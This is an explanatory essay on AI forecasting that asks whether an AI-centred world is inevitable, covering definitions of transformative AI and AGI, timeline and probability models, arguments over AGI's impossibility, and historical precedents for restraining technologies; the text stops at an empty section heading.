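# Is an AI-centred world a matter of when rather than if? Likelihood, timelines and the uneven path

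## What is an AI-centred world, and what is being claimed about it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as reading, calculating, planning or design. Since the field began in the 1950s, its researchers have argued about whether machines will one day match people across the whole range of such work. The question mattered little in practice for most of that time, but it matters a good deal now. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes human-level AI as a concrete target for many of the largest organisations in the field.

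An AI-centred world is one in which AI systems do most of the mental work on which the economy and research depend. The phrase is a working label with no official standing. It covers only mental work, so a world where people still lay bricks and nurse the sick could qualify. The systems must also be doing this work in practice, not just in laboratory demonstrations.

Many forecasters treat the arrival of such a world as a question of when, not if. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) sums up the message from some of the field's leading figures as "It's only a matter of time". Others of equal standing publicly disagree about the timing, as Kahn (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*.

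The AI systems in these arguments are mostly models, which are programs that use a very large set of numbers to turn an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). Developers set these numbers by training the model rather than writing them by hand. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous quantities of text, images or practice problems and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to bring the output closer to what the developers want. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train a model or to run the finished one.

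A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way so that researchers can compare models. Forecasters rely heavily on benchmarks, often by extending the trend in past scores. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, warns that such trends mostly follow what is easy to measure. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and given a goal. It takes a step, checks the result and picks the next step, sometimes for hours, without a person directing each one.

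### Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted a term for AI that would matter on the largest historical scale, whatever its resemblance to a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". A more detailed version lists three routes, any one of which would do:

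- AI systems able to perform, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI systems able to do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of its wages.
- A technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition.

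Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, later shortened all this to "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future".

Comparing AI's effects to those of the industrial revolution sets a higher bar than most readers suppose. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than any around the Black Death, the scientific revolution or the two world wars. People who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something far smaller. The bar is also imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for AI that outperforms people in many jobs to bring about change on that scale. Karnofsky had already conceded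 part of this, calling his own detailed definition far from precise and noting that neither version of his definition strictly implies the other.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world instead of its abilities, a distinction also drawn in the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry. Either could come without the other. A system that could only generate and test scientific hypotheses might transform the world while lacking many ordinary human skills. Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI might prove a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. Researchers also disagree about how to define AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy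 institute RAND, requires the ability to do most economically valuable work, while other authors require the ability to do any intellectual task a person can do.

### Four milestones that are easy to confuse

Between a capable model and a changed world lie at least four milestones, and public argument slides easily from one to another.

The narrowest definition is the automation of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposes a test in Planned Obsolescence. AI has automated the research if dismissing the leading AI company's whole technical staff would slow progress by less than 25 per cent. She calls the threshold arbitrary and places it on a scale with three points. At adequacy, AI makes some progress without people, however slowly. Farming has never reached this point, because tractors have multiplied what a farmer can grow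 but stand idle without people. At parity, removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the humans. At supremacy, output would rise if the humans left. Cotra reckons that switching between such definitions can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, divides the same range of AI capabilities by skill. An "Automated Coder" can replace a company's programmers. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" must also match the best human researcher at choosing experiments and learning from them.

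Automating mental work is much broader than automating AI research. It means AI can do nearly everything people do at a desk or on a screen, including law, design, administration and analysis. A system might be excellent at improving AI models and still handle a contract negotiation badly. An AI-centred world requires AI to reach this milestone and people to then put the ability to use.

Automating all occupations also requires automating physical jobs. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra thinks this could happen within a year or two of AI outdoing the best experts at computer-based tasks. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she discusses a more extreme condition, "self-sufficient" AI that, together with enough mines, factories and robots, could maintain and expand itself without any human labour.

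Experts' forecasts for these milestones are inconsistent. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some published AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The aggregate answers were about 70 years apart, even though an occupation looks like a set of tasks and the dates should therefore be close. The gap was still 56 years in the next round of the survey, published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

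Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations, unlike the one about tasks, came after questions about specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. Respondents may also have considered physical labour when answering one question but not the other. Or they may have pictured firms replacing their staff, although both questions included instructions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

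Adoption separates the first three milestones from a visibly changed economy, one in which AI's effects are plain in output, wages, employment and how firms organise themselves. For example, a model might be able to reconcile a ledger, draft a tax return and spot a doubtful invoice as well as a qualified accountant, and do so cheaply, before any firm relies on it. The client's records may sit in old software that the model cannot reach. Somebody has to sign the accounts and answer for them. An error rate that is good on a benchmark may be too high for an audit, so a careful partner has a person check every line, which removes most of the saving. Firms could take years to rebuild their procedures around the model, and it could take longer still for enough of them to do so that the effect shows up in national statistics.

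OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval from realistic job tasks, with the help of hundreds of experts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* observes that models matched the professionals soon after the benchmark's release, yet the economic impact of AI stayed muted. Epoch AI attributes this to the benchmark, which it thinks leaves out part of what jobs involve, but slow adoption would produce the same result. On the first explanation, the models cannot yet do the job, while on the second they can, but employers have not reorganised work to use them.

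People can therefore disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about what will follow once it can. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the AI company Anthropic, compared US workers with Anthropic's own staff. The two groups differed much more about what AI would be able to do than about what that would mean for jobs. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work within a few years, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

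### What a timeline is

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. Grace and colleagues built theirs from three points per person, for example the years by which a respondent saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each set of answers and averaged the curves. Headlines usually give only the median, the date by which the forecaster sees a 50 per cent chance that AI will have reached the milestone.

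The spread of a forecast matters at least as much as its median. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a timeline for the full automation of coding. His 10th percentile fell five years before his median, but his 90th fell more than fifty years after it. The median alone would make him sound confident of an early date, even though he saw a one in ten chance of waiting more than half a century. Forecasts built on compound growth tend to be lopsided in this way. If one forecaster has the effective supply of compute growing tenfold a year and another has it growing fivefold, their estimates differ by a factor of two after one year and about a thousand after ten. Genewein and colleagues therefore warn that a mean or median may be of little help to decision-makers.

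A forecast can also assign probabilities to a series of dates without implying that transformative AI is certain to arrive. Karnofsky put the chance of its arrival at more than 10 per cent by the first of three dates, about 50 per cent by the second and about two thirds by the third. The remaining third covers both the chance that it arrives later and the chance that it never does.

Many forecasts are also conditional on some assumption. In their question about tasks, Grace and colleagues assumed that science would continue without disruption. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement will continue, and they leave out the possibility of another "AI winter", a long lull in progress. The most common unstated assumption is that nobody deliberately slows the work down. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 per cent chance of reaching a milestone by some date without a deliberate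 slowdown, a 20 per cent chance with one, and a 30 per cent chance that a slowdown happens. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20, or 48 per cent. Allowing for a slowdown moves the forecast from above 50 per cent to slightly below it, although the forecaster's view of the technology has not changed.

### Three claims in one slogan

"When, not if" combines three claims. The first, eventual arrival, is that an AI-centred world is nearly certain, given enough time. The second, early arrival, is that it will probably come soon. The third, the uneven path, is that progress may speed up, slow or stall, and that there may be no single day when the world becomes AI-centred.

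A timeline can express only the first two claims. If we plot the probability that AI has reached a milestone by each future date, the curve rises over time. Eventual arrival means that the curve ends up close to 100 per cent, and early arrival means that it passes 50 per cent soon. The plot doesn't show the uneven path, which also makes the curve harder to draw, because a date of arrival assumes that there is a moment of arrival. Cotra says of her own adequacy mark that we "won't easily be able to tell" when AI research first passes it.

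This difficulty already arises in practice. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, while 3.9 per cent thought it could not be built, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports. So small a poll says little about the field at large, but its respondents disagreed about whether AGI had arrived even though they were all given the same definition. Evidence from ordinary work also suggests a blurred boundary. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI handled over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement, with little sign of abrupt jumps confined to narrow groups of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose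 from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025.

The claims that the path is "not straight" and "not binary" can also be held separately. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has said that the year in which anyone declares AGI matters far less than one "shockingly smooth exponential", in remarks reported by AI Magazine (2025). He gives little weight to a single threshold but still expects steady progress. Genewein and colleagues also doubt that there will be one great step and favour a series of transformative changes, but they leave the pace open because AI that improves AI could speed up progress and frictions could slow it down.

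Someone can hold any one of the three claims and reject the other two. A person who thinks nothing in nature limits thought to brains may accept eventual arrival but expect it to take centuries and depend on a single discovery. Another may think early arrival is probable because current methods are working, but expect it to come in one sudden leap (a fast "takeoff") and believe that if those methods fail, the world may well ban the technology or abandon it for good. Because early arrival would also count as eventual arrival, this second person must think eventual arrival is more likely than not, but is well short of nearly certain.

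The claim that the path will be uneven can also be made on its own. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail under real conditions before their makers can correct them. That takes time, and the public may not want to be test subjects. The argument supports a slow, halting advance and counts against early arrival, but it leaves open whether AI will ever take over most mental work.

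Sorting the claims this way removes some of the disagreement about AI's future, but far from all of it. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines even when they share a definition.

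## Is it certain to arrive eventually?

The case for eventual arrival does not depend on forecasting a date. It rests on five premises:

- Human-level intelligence is physically possible, because human brains have it.
- Machines can reproduce whatever it is in the brain that matters for mental work.
- People have lasting reasons to build such machines and put them to use.
- Nothing stops them for good.
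- There is enough time.

If all five are true, an AI-centred world will come at some point. Each looks plausible, but small doubts add up. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 77 per cent sure of all five. The philosopher Nick Bostrom hedged in this way in 2009. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he made a radical transformation of humanity depend on two conditions: that current technology trends continue indefinitely, and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) proves feasible. He thought both were likely but neither was guaranteed.

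### Can a machine do what a brain does?

The premise about physics is the hardest to deny. A brain is a physical object, so the laws of nature must permit at least one arrangement of matter that can prove theorems and manage a company. Only someone who thinks an immaterial soul does the reasoning has clear grounds to object.

Whether machines can reproduce what matters is more contentious. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, whom Fisher and Severini count among the strongest sceptics, hold that intelligence comes only from biological evolution and that something in the biological process probably rules out a non-biological version. According to Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the physicist Roger Penrose objects instead that human thought may be a computation of some kind, but not one that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model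 of a computer) could carry out. If Penrose is right, ordinary computers will never think as people do, though a device built on different physics still might.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that people are complex systems and that no model anyone can produce, with or without a computer, captures how such systems behave. They reject the common counterargument from the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical process, including a brain. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores as the result of leaked test questions, badly built tests and tuning models to the tests.

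Even if they are right about benchmarks, that only removes a reason to think AGI is near. Their case that AGI is impossible has to rest on their main argument, that no achievable model could cope with open-ended environments whose past is a poor statistical guide to their future. But human brains cope with those environments tolerably well without a perfect model of them, so they need to give a further reason why a machine could not do the same.

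Doing mental work is also easier for a machine than being like a person. A chess program can beat every champion without playing the moves a person would. An AI-centred world needs systems that can draft contracts, find proofs or design turbines, whatever method they use.

### A claimed proof that human-like AI is out of reach

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking is a form of computation. They deny that anyone could build a human-like mind in practice by machine learning, and they claim to have proved it. The problem, they say, is intractable: as situations become more complex, the time and data needed grow so fast that no real computer could keep up. They borrow a line from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who remarked that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

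Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw flawless samples of situations paired with the behaviour people show in them, may use any learning method, present or future, and knows that a suitable program exists. The task is to find a program A, small enough to fit in the available memory, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

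Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. The term ε(n) is a small margin over guessing, which may shrink as the complexity n of the situations grows, though not too fast. Ingenia only has to succeed with some non-negligible probability.

To show that this modest task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies a source of data and promises that either a small, efficient program predicts the data perfectly or no program of that size does appreciably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that telling the two cases apart is intractable. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Running it several times on the puzzle's data and testing the best resulting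 program on fresh samples would show whether that program beat chance, which would solve the puzzle quickly. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a reply since published in the same journal, argues that the error concerns the source of the data. Van Rooij and colleagues informally describe the data as records of human behaviour, but their proof allows data from any source that can be sampled efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strange sources that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. Human behaviour is highly structured (people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess), and the proof does not use that structure. It establishes that no method can learn everything, which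 computer scientists had known for decades.

Guerzhoy's best illustration is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", every step of the proof still applies, yet programs learned to label those photographs years ago. A similar substitution would "prove" that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

Repairing the proof would be difficult because it would require a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. The proof would also have to allow for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in leaning towards certain kinds of pattern, which can make an otherwise hopeless search easy. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because of their design. Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. Such parts may exist, but they tend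 to be uninteresting. For instance, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but we learn little from this about the rest of human thought.

The theorem also sets such a low standard that existing language models seem to meet it. Their replies are often ones a person would give, which is almost never true of a random string of letters. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that the likeness disappears under rigorous testing, and that models can succeed in simple situations yet fail in complex ones. This answer protects the theorem but leaves unclear how complex a situation must be before learning fails.

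Guerzhoy adds that evolution, a physical process, has already produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either an astronomically unlikely event happened on Earth or computer scientists' widespread but unproven belief that some problems are inherently hard (P ≠ NP) is wrong. He finds the second easier to accept. The argument is effective against anyone who thinks no physical process could produce such creatures in a feasible time. It offers engineers less reassurance, because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years to work with.

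Guerzhoy concedes that nobody has proved AGI inevitable either. His reply rebuts a supposed disproof, which leaves the premise plausible but unproven. Many of the sceptical arguments in his later survey concern what language models can learn from a feasible amount of data. Such doubts about current methods may be grounds for expecting AGI much later, without counting against other kinds of machine.

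### Motives, obstacles and time

The reasons to build such machines look likely to last. Mental work is expensive, and whoever automates it first stands to gain a great deal. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that, with so much to win, people would stop at nothing to be first. But the incentives have to keep up with the cost of research, which may be rising. Fisher and Severini cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must double every 13 years to keep the pace of discovery steady. Investors might also settle for narrower systems that earn most of the money, and patients or voters may want a person in some roles however good the machine is.

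The case for eventual arrival assumes that nothing stops the work permanently. A war or a financial crash would normally only delay it, and even a delay of a century is compatible with eventual arrival. A permanent stop could come from human extinction, a collapse from which industry never recovered, a ban that held indefinitely, or a technical ceiling that no later method got past.

There may be plenty of time. Karnofsky discusses civilisations that last for billions of years, although he estimates that economic growth cannot continue at its present rate for more than about another 8,000 years. A long future gives researchers more chances to succeed, but it also leaves more time for something to end the attempt permanently.

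### What a yearly chance adds up to

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate for an AI-centred world were a constant 2 per cent, an illustrative figure, the chance that it had arrived within t years would be 1 − 0.98^t. That is about 51 per cent after 35 years, 78 per cent after 74 years (the span from 2026 to 2100) and 98 per cent after 200 years. "When, not if" is intuitive mostly because even a small yearly chance becomes a near certainty if it never fades and nothing interrupts it.

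Now let a permanent stop have its own yearly hazard, s, beside the hazard of arrival, h. In the first year, arrival has probability h. It can happen in the second year only if neither event happened in the first, which gives (1 − h − s) × h, and so on for each later year. The sum of the whole series is

h + (1 − h − s)h + (1 − h − s)²h + … = h / (h + s)

If the yearly chance of arrival (h) is 2 per cent and the yearly chance of a permanent stop (s) is 0.5 per cent, the probability of eventual arrival is 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. Waiting longer cannot raise it, because in the other 20 per cent of cases the stop comes first. For the probability to reach 99 per cent with the same h, s would have to be about one in 5,000.

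The probability of eventual arrival depends only on the ratio of the two rates, while their size determines how soon arrival comes. A slowdown that halves h to 1 per cent without changing s therefore postpones arrival and also cuts its eventual probability from 80 to 67 per cent. If the slowdown also reduced the risk of catastrophe, the eventual probability could stay the same or rise.

Even if the yearly chance of arrival never reaches zero, eventual arrival is not certain, because that chance may fall too quickly. Suppose it starts at 2 per cent and each year is 5 per cent lower than the year before, perhaps because the easy ideas run out. The yearly chances then add up to only about 0.4 over all future time, and the probability of arrival never exceeds about 33 per cent. If the yearly chance falls more slowly, for instance in proportion to one over the number of years elapsed, arrival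 still becomes nearly certain in the end.

### Seventy years without success

Nobody can observe the hazard rate directly, but one way to estimate it uses only how long people have tried and failed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially treats every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2), which is the success rate we would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

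Historians usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt at AGI, there have been 70 failures by 2026, and the chance for the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4 per cent. To find the chance by 2100, we multiply the chances of failure for each of the next 74 years:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 144/145 = 71/145

Nearly all the terms cancel. The chance of continued failure is 49 per cent, which leaves 51 per cent for success by 2100.

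The rule's probability of arrival climbs towards 100 per cent as the period it covers gets longer. This is not evidence that an AI-centred world will eventually arrive, because the rule's starting assumption guarantees the result. The rule assumes that the chance of arrival is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives no weight to the possibility that it is exactly zero.

The rule also ignores nearly everything we know about AI. It treats 1974 and 2026 as equally good attempts, though 2026 has vastly more researchers and compute, and it takes no account of what current systems can do. It assumes that every year so far was a failure, which more than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll would dispute. Worst of all, a person who applied it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year and 91 per cent within a decade.

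Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for Open Philanthropy, kept the idea of counting failures and replaced the implausible start. A prior is a probability held before looking at the detailed evidence. His are "semi-informative" because they draw on common sense and the history of other technologies, but leave out any judgement about how close today's systems are to AGI. They depend on four choices:

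- The probability of success on the first trial. Davidson favours a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for a single year, after considering what would be sensible for other ambitious technologies that a serious field of research was trying to build.
- How quickly failures should lower that probability.
- The date from which to start counting.
- What counts as a trial, which might be a calendar year, a given percentage increase in total research effort, or a given percentage increase in the compute used for the largest systems.

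In the simplest version, a first-trial probability of 1/X becomes 1/(X + n) after n failures. Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. With Davidson's central value of 300 for X, the chance after seventy failures is 1/370, or about 0.3 per cent, for the next year, and roughly 17 per cent by 2100. The figure for 2100 is a third of the one from Laplace's rule, and the only difference is the probability assumed for 1956.

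Counting research effort or compute instead of years raises the estimates again. Both were growing quickly, so the coming decades would contain many more trials than a count of years would imply. On Davidson's central settings, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent with calendar years, 8 per cent with researcher-years and 15 per cent with compute. He then combined the versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and adjusted all the weights to account for AGI not having been developed by 2020.

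| Davidson's settings and results | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, for one calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Probability of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central version starts with a 10 per cent weight on arrival being impossible, so it can never give more than a 90 per cent chance of eventual arrival. Davidson says he set that weight by intuition, so the figure illustrates a reasonable doubt rather than measuring it.

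On the forum LessWrong, one critic responded to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the method, by calling the approach "useless". The critic argued that AGI has no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson had anticipated the complaint about trials. He argues that nobody has to believe in literal trials, because the method amounts to a probability distribution over how much time, labour or compute AGI will take, and the choice of inputs matters far more than the shape of the distribution. That answers the complaint, but the first-trial probability is still a guess, and it affects the result more than anything else.

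The method is more useful for showing that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against its arriving soon. On Davidson's figures, someone could put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5 per cent only if they would have expected, before AI research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Who has to prove what?

Karnofsky uses Davidson's result to answer the common reaction that a forecast of transformative AI this century is too wild to accept without extraordinary evidence. He suggests that when a claim seems too wild, there is usually some simple way of looking at it that makes it very improbable, and the arguments for the claim have to overcome that starting point. He considers several such starting points for AI.

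One objection is that few centuries can be the most important in history. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, so the chance that any given century is one of them is tiny. Karnofsky replies that this century is visibly unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the last two hundred years than in all earlier history. He raises the starting probability to about 1 in 1,000, which he admits is still roughly a hundred times lower than his own estimate.

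Steady economic growth provides another. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and AI on the scale he describes would break that pattern. He grants that this makes him sceptical of very early dates. But over a much longer span, growth has mostly accelerated, and one extrapolation of that trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He does not rely heavily on the projection, but thinks it shows that steady growth is a poor reason to rule out a break.

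Karnofsky finds Davidson's priors lower than his own probabilities, but not by much, and concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous. Moving from Davidson's 20 per cent by 2100 (odds of 1 to 4) to Karnofsky's two thirds (2 to 1) would require the detailed evidence about AI to be eight times as probable in a world where AI arrives by 2100 as in one where it does not. Strong evidence can meet that requirement, and Karnofsky's case for taking the possibility seriously still stands.

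Near certainty is harder to defend. A person who puts eventual arrival at 99 per cent has to rule out nearly every kind of permanent stop, as well as the possibility that the chance of arrival in any given year dwindles towards zero. Better benchmark scores provide little evidence about either.

### Philosophies of history

Fisher and Severini think such disagreements have less to do with technical facts than with beliefs about how history works. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Vinge and later the inventor Ray Kurzweil held the strong version of the first view, that the transformation is inevitable. Bostrom held the weak version, that it is only likely. Weak sceptics offer rival long-range forecasts, while strong sceptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden doubt that anyone can make useful ones.

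According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions that science cannot settle. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and would we recognise it? How far ahead can we reasonably predict technology? And will innovation outpace the obstacles, keep up with them, or fall behind?

Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree on the last question. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, with fast growth and then a plateau, but he believes that each new technology takes over from the last and keeps overall progress exponential. Modis thinks progress as a whole follows an S-curve. Both kinds of curve-fitting have a poor record. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In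 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument, because they must defend all of the following: the possibility of machine intelligence, the stability of long-run historical patterns and continued exponential growth. This is a fair criticism of confident forecasts that AGI is near. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AGI will arrive eventually, since slow and irregular progress could be enough as long as the effort never ends. Some of the disagreements are also mathematical or empirical rather than philosophical. Guerzhoy found a specific gap in a proof, and researchers can test what a given system can do.

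### Who gains from talk of inevitability?

Many of the people who call advanced AI inevitable also sell it. OpenAI's Sam Altman described the coming future as "unstoppable" in 2021, and Fisher and Severini find a similar confidence in Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Van Rooij and colleagues say that one use of the term "AI" is as a marketing label that helps to sell products and attract funding. They object to companies that claim to be on the verge of AGI "whether we want to or not", and say it is false and misleading to call AGI inevitable in the foreseeable future. Claims of inevitability can also weaken opposition, since there seems little point in regulating something that nobody can prevent.

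A claim can be true even if the company making it stands to profit, and people who warn about AI are accused of self-interest too. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some executives who give such warnings of wanting rules that would shut out their competitors. It is sensible to give little weight to any company's assurance that its product is bound to succeed, and to look for evidence from other sources.

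Fisher and Severini's more serious worry is that believing AGI is inevitable can help make it so. Governments and companies that think AGI is bound to come have a strong reason to build it first, so they spend more and accept greater risks. In the earlier calculation, their belief raises h. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. But if its arrival depends on what these competitors believe, they could still decide against building it.

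## Could people choose to delay or prevent it?

A lasting prohibition could prevent an AI-centred world, but it would have to stop everyone who could build one, for as long as anyone could. A ban that a later government repeals only delays that world, as does a ban in one country while others carry on. A delay can still change the odds that an AI-centred world eventually arrives, as the formula for a permanent stop showed, but only through what else happens in the meantime.

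Katja Grace, who also led the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, thinks people dismiss delay too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she writes that they often assume stalling AI achieves nothing unless it can be stalled for ever. Her idea of slowing down includes cutting general funding, moving researchers to safer kinds of AI, and halting one category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. That halt could become permanent if the systems turned out to be dangerous by nature.

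### What has made restraint hold or fail

Grace's main claim is that restraint in developing technology is common. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Useful inventions also go undeveloped when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She infers from such cases that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. Her list also includes human cloning, biological weapons and nuclear power, where restraint held or failed for quite different reasons.

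Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Many countries soon banned the cloning of people, and nobody has since produced a confirmed human clone. People gave up little by forgoing it, because Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs and fertility clinics already offered most would-be parents another way to have a baby. A clinic could hide an attempt for a while, but a DNA test could later show that the child was a clone. Grace notes that countries have held back from cloning and from altering human genes without any explicit agreement between them. A court in China sent a scientist to prison for editing the genes of babies.

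AI has few of these brakes. Companies can sell a half-perfected AI system, unlike a half-perfected clone, so each step towards AGI helps to pay for the next. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. Most governments gave them up easily, because a weapon that drifts with the wind and may infect one's own troops has limited military use. But the signatories never agreed on inspections, and a laboratory that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons and expected to escape notice, signed the convention and then ran a large secret programme for almost two decades.

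As with germ weapons, the same AI research can serve harmless or dangerous ends, and an accident could hurt the country responsible for it. Research on better algorithms is also about as easy to hide as a laboratory. Training the largest models is much harder to hide because it takes enormous data centres and advanced chips from a handful of suppliers.

Nuclear reactors are hard to conceal too, and they take years and billions of dollars to build, which gives opponents many chances to stop one. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, stricter rules, rising costs and public fear slowed construction across much of the West. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Other fuels could fill the gap, so stopping did little to weaken a country against its rivals. But China kept building, and some governments that had turned against reactors later changed their minds.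 Data centres are just as visible, and a bad accident might turn the public against them in the same way. Giving up advanced AI would be riskier than giving up reactors, though, because a country without it would still face the companies, armies and hackers that had it.

Another of Grace's examples, the moratorium on recombinant DNA (genes spliced from one organism into another), is closer to what AI companies discussed in 2026. In 1974 leading biologists called on their colleagues to suspend certain experiments. They wanted the field to continue, and the pause gave them time to work out safety rules. The following year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on the rules, and most of the work resumed. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, most of them depended on public grants, and hardly anyone yet had a large financial stake in the results.

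### The reply from competition and falling costs

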